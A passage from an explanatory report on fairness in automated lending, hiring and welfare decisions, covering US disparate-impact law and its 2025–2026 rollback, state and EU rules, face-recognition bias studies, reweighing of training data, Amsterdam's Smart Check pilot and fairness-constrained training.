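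The guideline was written for jobs rather than loans, and it works badly when nearly everyone succeeds. A lender that approved 98% of group A and 90% of group B would have a ratio of 0.92, although it refused people from group B five times as often.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The last step of the legal test gives a company a reason to look for alternatives before anyone sues. Many models can predict repayment about equally well and still approve different people. A lender can train a range of models with different features, settings and training samples, discard those that perform worse than its present model, and compare the gaps between groups in the rest.

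Suppose one candidate model uses rent payments as well as bank records. It approves 450 people, as the old model did, and again 400 repay and 50 default.

| | Old model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved, and repay | 300 | 284 |
| Group A: approved, and default | 30 | 26 |
| Group B: approved, and repay | 100 | 116 |
| Group B: approved, and default | 20 | 24 |
| Impact ratio | 0.55 | 0.68 |
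| True positive rate, A / B | 83% / 62.5% | 79% / 72.5% |

The lender earns the same amount from either model, so it would have trouble explaining in court why it needed the old one, unless the rent data are expensive to obtain. With the new model, 16 more creditworthy people from group B get loans, but 16 fewer from group A do. The ratio is still below 0.8, but a less discriminatory alternative only has to reduce the disparity.

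If a lender tries hundreds of models on the same test files and keeps the one with the smallest gap, some of that model's advantage will be luck. The lender should therefore measure that model's gap again on files that weren't used in the search. The choice is harder when the fairer model earns slightly less. The three-step test doesn't specify what percentage of profit a lender must give up, so every case is open to argument.

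### When the correction is itself disparate treatment

US law explicitly bars employers from correcting test results by group. During the 1980s, some public employment agencies reported an applicant's aptitude score as a ranking within the applicant's own racial group. Congress outlawed the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

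Separate thresholds for men and women in a hiring test therefore break the law even if they equalise true positive rates. Whether a score software computes from a CV is an "employment-related test" is arguable, but an employer who assumes it isn't takes a serious risk. A runtime correction that raises or lowers a candidate's result because of race or sex faces the same problem, however small the change. The 1991 ban does not cover credit, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, so a lender that uses an applicant's race or sex to set a threshold also risks a claim of disparate treatment.

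The Supreme Court dealt with a less direct correction in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant and captain. Black and Hispanic candidates passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates, well below the four-fifths threshold, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The firefighters who sued, nearly all of them white, had scored well enough to have a chance of promotion. The court held, five to four, that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment. An employer could do this only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Besides the low pass rates, the city needed evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

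The majority also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Many defenders of fairness corrections rely on this distinction. They argue that a lender may use group data to compare candidate models during development, then launch one that never receives an applicant's group. Each applicant is scored by the same formula, just as each firefighter would have taken the same redesigned exam. The Justice Department accepted something closer to group-aware correction in its 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements.

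Critics answer that a developer who picks a model because it approves more of group B has still made a decision based on group membership, only earlier. Whenever the choice is made, 16 creditworthy people from group A lose loans under the alternative model. But *Ricci* suggests that timing does matter. New Haven discarded the exam results after identifiable people had taken the exam and could see what they stood to lose. A lender that compares its models before anyone applies is in a stronger position than one that replaces a model after seeing which applicants it favoured. It is stronger still if the lender can give another reason for its choice, such as better prediction of group B's repayments. *Ricci* concerned a written exam, so it is uncertain how courts will apply it to choosing between models.

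### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability in all contexts "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

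The most important change for lenders came when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from 21 July 2026 (CFPB, 2026). The new rule removes the "effects test" that the regulation had contained since 1977 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*) and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026).

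The same rule restricts the most direct legal way to repair past disadvantage. Regulation B allows *special purpose credit programs*, through which a lender can offer credit to a defined group with particular needs. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders can no longer define that group by race, colour, national origin or sex, and for-profit lenders face additional requirements. Lee (2026) reports in *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* that the bureau had also withdrawn its 2020 guidance on these programmes in June. A lender therefore has much less room to serve group B through a separate programme instead of changing its main model.

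In housing, the change is less complete. HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rule and leave the standard to the courts. By August it had not finalized that proposal. It then proposed to delete similar provisions from its rules for recipients of HUD funds and invited comments for another 60 days.

The August notice gives the fullest argument for the retreat. HUD (2026) reasons that an organisation can create a disparate impact without knowing it, so it must examine outcomes by race to protect itself. If it finds a gap, it comes under pressure to close it by treating racial groups differently. On this account, disparate-impact liability pushes organisations into the intentional discrimination that the Constitution forbids.

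That pressure is real, because a lender cannot search for a less discriminatory alternative without counting approvals by group, and the four-fifths figure gives nervous lawyers a number to aim at. But the argument is not enough to support HUD's conclusion. Disparate-impact law does not require equal outcomes, and a lender with a well-justified model and no better alternative can keep using that model even if approval rates differ by group. In *Ricci*, the court limited race-conscious responses but left disparate-impact doctrine in place. The argument also does not address the cost model in the earlier hospital study, which passed over sicker Black patients without using race. A law confined to intentional discrimination would do little about such a mistake.

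Agencies can stop bringing cases and rewrite their own rules, but they cannot repeal Title VII. HUD also cannot overrule the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, which allows disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and is cited in Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. These claims are less secure under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act because the Supreme Court has not decided whether that law allows them. HUD's notice relies on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 ruling that judges decide for themselves what a statute means. That ruling also allows a judge to reject the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's reading of the credit statute.

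Two groups of plaintiffs have challenged the rule in court. In the later case, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations challenge the rule's removal of the effects test, its limits on special purpose programmes, and its narrowing of the ban on discouraging applicants. Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, sets out their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second suit against the rule.

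### States, cities and private lawsuits

State law can still impose requirements that federal agencies no longer enforce. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that on 17 September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general stated in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remained enforceable and that they would continue to enforce them. The guidance covers lending, housing, employment, education and healthcare. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules of their own.

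The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the association wins on that ground, the same argument could be used against any state rule that requires lenders to reduce a gap between groups. For now, a national lender that stops checking for disparate impact because the federal bureau is no longer interested in it risks liability in several states.

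Colorado went further than other states, then scaled back its law. The original 2024 AI law would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. The department objected both to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and to an exemption for systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In its complaint, it argued that the law "compels discrimination" (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

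Colorado's governor signed a replacement law on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, including those on loans and jobs. A company must tell people that it uses automated technology that materially influences such decisions. If the result goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. That person can ask to correct inaccurate data and, where "commercially reasonable", have a human reconsider the decision. Companies must also keep records for at least three years.

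None of the new duties requires a company to measure the gap between groups. Developers and users of the technology remain liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, each for its share of the fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own conduct to the other. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties, and that office filed draft rules on 11 August to fill in the details.

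New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to measure group outcomes but sets no target for them. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it within the year before use, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules define each group's rate as the share of its members who score above the median. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.55 could comply by publishing it. A rejected candidate might then use the figure to support a claim under another law.

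*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether such a claim can reach the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they show why the federal retreat has limits in employment, where private plaintiffs can rely on statutes without waiting for an agency. Starr's *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims* describes a newer California suit alleging that Meta's use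 of AI in layoffs harmed employees on protected leave.

### Using group data under EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates training data directly. It classes systems that screen job applicants, and most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act does not specify a fairness measure, so a European lender still has to choose between the targets above.

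Checking for bias requires data on group membership, and EU privacy law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems when such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age do not count as especially sensitive, so a lender can compare men with women without using this exception, although ordinary privacy rules still apply.

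The exception covers finding and correcting bias, but it does not allow a lender to set a different threshold for each ethnic group. Doing so could amount to direct discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate treatment.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal extended the exception to companies that use AI systems as well as those that provide them, and to systems outside the high-risk class. It also replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" and postponed the high-risk duties for lending and hiring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. A lender that plans to test its model with data on ethnicity should check which wording is in force at the time, because the looser standard would make it easier to justify collecting the data.

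## Collecting and rebalancing training data

A lender that lawfully holds group data can use it to rebalance its training data, either by collecting more files from group B or by changing how much each existing file counts. With both methods, the finished model doesn't need the applicant's group as an input, which makes a disparate treatment claim harder to bring. Whether the model then treats the groups more equally depends on why it treated them unequally before and how closely later applicants resemble the people in the training files.

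### Gender Shades

The best-known case for diverse data is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Two existing sets of test photographs were poorly suited to finding errors on darker skin, because lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one and 86% of the other. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by sex and skin type, using a dermatologists' scale.

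A year later, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported in *Actionable Auditing* how newer versions of the programs did on the same photographs. The table gives the share of each group whose gender the programs got wrong.

| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Darker-skinned men, 2017 | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Darker-skinned women, 2017 | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
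| Darker-skinned women, 2018 | 1.5% | 17.0% | 4.1% |

Microsoft's low overall error rate of 6.3% in 2017 hid the fact that its program misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Face++ was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, so a comparison by skin type alone would have understated its problem with darker-skinned women.

Microsoft said that it had both broadened its training data and improved the classifier, so the second test does not show how much each change helped. The companies also knew by then what kind of photograph to expect. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 23%. This suggests that publicity reduced the errors more than general progress in the industry did.

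### Gaps in current face recognition

Face recognition is a different task, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested hundreds of these programs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the error rate on good frontal photographs fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. The best program in January 2025 missed about one true match in 800.

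Large gaps remain in false matches, where a program mistakes one person for another. In NIST's March 2025 results, the top performer's false match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Averaged over the ten best programs, the rate was 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

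The gaps also appear when a program searches a whole database for one face. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) presents NIST results for searches on people who were not in the database, so any match was false. One program gave false matches in about one in 500 searches for Eastern European women, but at the same setting it gave them in one in 16 for East Asian women and one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Police use such searches to find suspects. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, mostly of Black people, although poor photographs and careless police work contributed.

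The exact ratios are uncertain. Narrow groups, such as West African women over 65, supply less data, and dividing one noisy estimate by another increases the noise. Cameras and lighting also vary between countries. The chief scientist of one leading face recognition company told the Federation that the company finds only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups in practice.

More training data can address only part of the problem. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photography, such as too little light on a dark face or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person, and more training data cannot fix that. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, and NIST lists too few training images of a group as one possible cause. A 2011 comparison supports this explanation, since Western programs did better on white faces than on East Asian ones and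 East Asian programs did the reverse.

A dataset with equal numbers of faces from each group can still be unbalanced in other ways. BUPT-Balancedface contains equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that "Asian" may be too broad a category to balance on. Some companies have greatly reduced the performance gaps between groups from one version to the next, while others have let them grow, so higher accuracy does not guarantee smaller gaps.

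### What consent costs

Most large face datasets use images from the web of people who never agreed to take part. In November 2025, Sony AI released an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) describes it as the first public, globally diverse dataset of human images whose subjects consented. The participants came from 81 countries or regions and were told about the project's risks before agreeing, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. The project took three years, and Sony paid the participants, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025).

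The only available cost figure for Sony's FHIBE comes from AllMind AI, a news-summary site, which puts the initial collection at more than $750,000 for 10,318 images of 1,981 people. That is about $73 an image, or $380 a person. FHIBE is for testing models, and training sets are usually far larger. MS-Celeb-1M, which academic researchers commonly use, has ten million photographs of public figures. At FHIBE's price per image, a set of that size would cost more than $700 million. The price would presumably fall with scale, and a developer could pay only for images of the groups it lacks, but the cost helps explain why developers still scrape the web.

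Even as a test set, FHIBE is limited by its size. It averages about 24 people per country, who form only 276 different pairs. That is too few to measure a false match rate of one in 15,000 in a single country, though a developer could still use FHIBE to find large gaps between broad groups.

### Global data for image-text models

Developers of models that match images with text can add variety to their training data much more cheaply by discarding less of what they already have. Many keep only web images with English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget et al., 2024) compares otherwise similar models trained on English-only data, on captions in all languages, and on the same worldwide captions translated into English. It tests them on four collections chosen for cultural or geographic variety, including Dollar Street, which shows household objects from homes at different income levels.

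Both worldwide versions beat the English-only one on all four tests by a wide margin. The translated version's success suggests that the gain came largely from the images, not only from learning more languages. On Dollar Street, the English-only filter hurt performance most for low-income and non-Western households. But removing the filter lowered scores on ImageNet and COCO, two standard tests made up largely of Western images, so a developer who judged training data by those tests alone would keep it. Pouget and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by training on worldwide data first and on English data afterwards.

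An overlapping team later found similar results. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) increased the training data to 100 billion image-text pairs. At that scale, scores on many Western-centred tests had almost stopped improving, but scores on tests of cultural diversity still rose substantially. They also found that filtering for "quality", a common step, can remove the rarer material that produced these gains.

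*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two biases that balancing the training data might correct. A *representation bias* is a general preference for one group, as when a model links photographs of men to neutral captions more readily than it does photographs of women. An *association bias* links a group to something specific, such as men to the word "engineer". The researchers selected and weighted training examples so that each group appeared equally often and no group was tied to particular occupations.

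Further training on the balanced data worked well against representation bias but less well against association bias. Balancing also tended to improve image classification but sometimes made the models worse at finding the right image for a caption. Most of that harm disappeared with better data filtering and a newer model design. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for such mixed results. Balancing removes a statistical link between group and label, but the link may have several causes, and the balanced data may not resemble data from a world in which only the unwanted cause is absent.

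### Reweighing the loan files

The standard way to balance a table of records is *reweighing*, which Kamiran and Calders (2012) set out in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification Without Discrimination*. Each file keeps its features and label but receives a weight, and during training an error on a file with weight 2 counts twice. For a person in group g with label y, the weight is

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

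The numerator is how common that combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Combinations that are rarer than expected therefore gain weight.

Suppose the lender knew which of the 1,000 applicants would repay. Group A makes up 60% of the applicants, 52% of all applicants would repay, and 36% are group A members who would repay. The weight for group A members who would repay is 0.6 × 0.52 / 0.36, or 0.87.

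| | Files | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |
| Group A, defaulted | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |
| Group B, repaid | 160 | 1.3 | 208 |
| Group B, defaulted | 240 | 0.8 | 192 |

The weighted repayment rate is now 52% in both groups (312 of 600 in group A and 208 of 400 in group B). A model trained on these files no longer gains accuracy by using group membership alone to predict repayment. Its decisions can still differ by group because income and other features differ between the groups.

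The method is meant to keep the model from learning the 20-point difference between the groups. If the difference is real and the model can tell the groups apart, whether from a group column or from proxies, the scores become wrong in a predictable way. The weights multiply the odds of repayment by 1.3/0.8, or 1.63, in group B and by 0.87/1.2, or 0.72, in group A. Someone in group B with a true 80% chance of repaying has odds of 4 to 1. The model would give odds of 6.5 to 1, a score of 87%. The lender breaks even at 86%, so it would approve the loan.

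Reweighing then has the same effect as setting separate thresholds for each group. To be approved, an applicant from group B needs about a 79% true chance of repaying, and one from group A needs about 89%. The lender pays for the difference, because out of 100 loans to people with an 80% chance, only 80 would be repaid, and the 20 failures would cost as much as 120 good loans earn.

If the difference comes from faulty records, such as files that omit informal loans, the same shift moves the scores in the right direction. But the weights are exactly right only if the two true rates are equal. They also reduce the influence of every default in group B, including the genuine ones, because the formula can't distinguish faulty files from accurate ones.

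Reweighing also does not add data about people missing from the training set. Applying it to the files of the lender's 450 actual borrowers would set both groups' repayment rates to 89% but add no information about the 550 people the lender refused.

### Copying, collecting and generating files

The lender could reach the same balance by *resampling*, which means copying some files and dropping others. It would copy 48 files of people in group B who repaid and 48 of people in group A who defaulted, and drop 48 from each of the other two categories. Resampling works with software that does not accept weights, but it wastes the dropped files, and a flexible model may memorise the copies. Kamiran and Calders also describe a version that copies and drops files near the borderline between approval and refusal, where they have the most influence on decisions.

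A more drastic technique from the same paper, *massaging*, changes labels. The lender would relabel 48 defaulters in group B as having repaid and 48 repayers in group A as having defaulted. This gives the same totals, but the files then contain 96 labels the lender knows are false, which would be hard to defend to an auditor.

Targeted collection is the only one of these methods that adds new facts about real people. It can be expensive in lending, because the missing facts are about people the lender expects to default. Of the 280 people the lender refused in group B, 60 would have repaid. If it lent to ten of the 280 at random, it could expect about two to repay and eight to default. The loss would be roughly what 45 good loans earn, or nearly half the profit on its existing loans. Smaller trial loans would cost less. Lending only to people just below the threshold would also cost less,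 but the lender would then learn little about everyone else.

*Synthetic data* are records that a program generates after learning the patterns in real ones. If the lender had 50 files from group B and generated 500 more, the new files would repeat whatever errors and omissions the first 50 contained. The larger number could also make the lender overconfident about how well its model works for the group. The lender should therefore test the model only on real people's files.

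Synthetic images have worked better, possibly because an image generator can apply what it has learned from one group's pictures to another's. *Generative Models Improve Fairness of Medical Classifiers Under Distribution Shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) added generated tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs to real ones, concentrating on conditions and groups with few real examples. This improved diagnosis in under-represented groups, especially on data from new sources.

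### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model that affected real people, and kept counting its errors by group after it went live. The city began designing the model in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped the model would help it investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

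Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, and trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data, found two weaknesses in those files, described in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that its label, "investigation worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in ordinary practice.

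The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. The first model failed on this measure. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, and was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

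By another measure, the model was less reliable for Dutch applicants. About 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch applicants. The two measures conflict for the same reason as in the COMPAS dispute, which is that the groups were labeled at different rates. The published figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in the data were labeled "investigation worthy". Because of this difference, a gap would have remained even if the model had met the city's own target. If it had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

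The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among "investigation worthy" cases, and did the opposite among the remaining cases. In another test on old applications, the new model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. The bias against men remained because the weights did not address it, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Lighthouse Reports also found a wider gap in the reliability of flags.

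The city had consulted widely by then, and the consulting firm Deloitte was among those that approved the project. A council of welfare recipients and advocates objected in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that weights based on migration background would not protect groups such as migrant women.

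In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. (The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry on the system, dates the pilot to April–July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June–August.) The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men, a reversal of both earlier gaps. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications with real problems.

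The model probably flagged too many applicants because the developers had trained it on files in which most cases deserved investigation, so its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The reversal is harder to explain. The weights had balanced the labels among people the city had once chosen to investigate, but that balance did not necessarily hold among everyone who applied in 2023.

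Chance may also have contributed. If, for example, the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 16% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 3.5 percentage points, which is less than two standard errors. The earlier measurements were also imperfect because the city could not exactly reproduce its own split between training and test data.

The team asked for about one more year to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" state that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

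When the city stopped the model, applicants went back to being screened by caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the model meant choosing that process without correcting it. It is unclear whether the model was less fair than the caseworkers during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The decision to stop was still reasonable, because the model led to more investigations without finding more errors and so failed at its main purpose, whatever its effect on each group.

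### When a corrected model moves

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem on a much larger scale in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, training thousands of models to detect disease, mainly in chest X-rays. Such models can often infer a patient's race, sex and age from the image, and may use them as a shortcut, much as a lending model can lower the score of everyone in a postcode. Models that learned more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups.

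The researchers then applied several corrections, including resampling. These closed much of the gap on new images from the same source, with little loss of accuracy. But the models with the smallest gaps on those images were often not the fairest on images from other hospitals. Patients, scanners and doctors' labeling habits differ between hospitals, so a correction that cancels a shortcut at one hospital can be too strong or too weak at another. The models that stayed fairest tended to be those that had learned the least demographic information. A hospital choosing between models may therefore learn more from how much demographic information each model has learned than from the developer's fairness figures.

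Very large training sets have not solved this problem. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues used five data sets from around the world to test models that learn from X-rays and the accompanying reports, without separate disease labels. Compared with radiologists, the models more often missed disease in women and Black patients, and even more often in Black women. The results with synthetic images are more hopeful because the gains were largest on data from new sources. But those gains were in accuracy for groups that had too few examples, and they don't show that a gap closed by reweighing would stay closed.

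### Which causes more data can remove

Adding examples from a group reduces errors caused by training the model on too few of them. The improvement in gender classifiers and the gains from worldwide image data both fit this explanation. There must be enough new examples, and they must also resemble the images the model will process in use, in both lighting and size.

Reweighing and resampling suit cases where group and label are linked in the training data but not among the people the model will score. This can happen when investigators have opened cases against one nationality on weaker grounds than against others, or when a hospital's X-rays of older patients come mostly from its intensive care ward. If the link also exists among future loan applicants, removing it from the training data distorts the scores, and the lender should be able to explain why it wants that result. Neither method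 corrects wrong labels or a badly chosen target.

The lender can check which situation it is in by setting aside its most recent applications, or those from a branch it did not train on, and comparing the groups' error rates there. If the gap closes only in the older files, the correction probably depends on who happened to be in them. Even a good result needs checking again once the model is in use, because it may not hold, as happened in Amsterdam after tests on past applications had shown the gap between nationalities almost closed.

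## Training and thresholds under a fairness constraint

A fairness constraint lets a lender set a limit on the gap between groups in advance. If the lender reweighs its files instead, it learns how large a gap remains only after seeing the model's decisions. It can apply a constraint during training or by moving the approval cut-offs afterwards. Moving the cut-offs is simpler and appears to work at least as well on tabular data such as loan files. Either method leaves somebody worse off, and a lender can satisfy some constraints by harming one group without helping the other.

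### Training with a cap on the gap

Ordinary training looks for the model h with the lowest error. With a cap of ε on the gap in approval rates, the problem becomes

minimise error(h) subject to |P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)| ≤ ε

If ε is 0.05, approval rates of 55% and 50% are acceptable, but 55% and 30% are not. Equal opportunity compares the two approval rates only among people who would repay.

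Most learning algorithms add up errors one example at a time, so they cannot directly handle a condition on whole groups. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) converted the condition into losses that differ between examples, which these algorithms can handle. Their *reductions* method is a game between two players. The learner fits the model with the lowest total loss under the current penalties. The other player raises the penalty on any constraint that the learner's models have broken, and the learner then fits a new model. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its choice.

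Suppose that a wrong approval and a wrong refusal each carry a loss of 1, and that the learner's first model approves 55% of group A and 30% of group B. The second player might add 0.2 to the loss for approving anyone in A and subtract 0.3 from the loss for approving anyone in B. With 600 applicants in A and 400 in B, these adjustments cancel out. For a person who will repay with probability p, refusal has an expected loss of p, and approval has an expected loss of 1 − p plus the adjustment. If the features reveal group membership, the learner now does best by approving people in A whose chance of repaying is above 60% and people in B whose chance is above 35%. Without the adjustments, the threshold would be 50% for everyone. If the new model overshoots and favours group B, the second player shifts the adjustments back.

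The method needs group data during training, but the finished models do not have to take group as an input. Models without that input apply the different standards through proxies such as postcode. Someone from group A who lives in a mostly group B postcode may therefore benefit, while someone from group B who lives elsewhere may not.

The result is a mixture of the models from all the rounds, and the system draws one at random for each applicant. Suppose one model's approval rate is 15 points higher for group A and another's is 5 points higher for group B. Using the first for a quarter of applicants and the second for the rest gives no gap on average. But two people with identical files can get different answers, which the lender may find hard to explain. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a version that tries a grid of penalties and keeps a single model. It is practical only with few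 constraints, since four groups would mean searching three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the software for the reductions method works with any learning algorithm that can fit a model and make predictions. The method can enforce demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not predictive parity or calibration, which group people by the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets of about 8,000 to 60,000 people. The method greatly reduced the gaps between groups, usually with little loss of accuracy, while reweighing often left a substantial gap.

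*Adversarial debiasing* is another way to constrain training. As *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes it, developers add a second model, trained to predict each person's group from the first model's output. The first model is penalized whenever the second predicts correctly, so it learns to reveal less about group. If its output reveals nothing about group, approval rates are equal across groups, which is demographic parity.

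### Moving the cut-offs after training

Hardt and colleagues proposed leaving the trained model unchanged and choosing a separate cut-off for each group. In the loan example, equal opportunity requires approving 133 of the 160 people in group B who would repay. Suppose a cut-off low enough to do this also approves 45 people in the group who would not repay.

| | Group A | Group B, old cut-off | Group B, lower cut-off |
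|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repay | 300 | 100 | 133 |
| Approved, and default | 30 | 20 | 45 |
| Approval rate | 55% | 30% | 44.5% |
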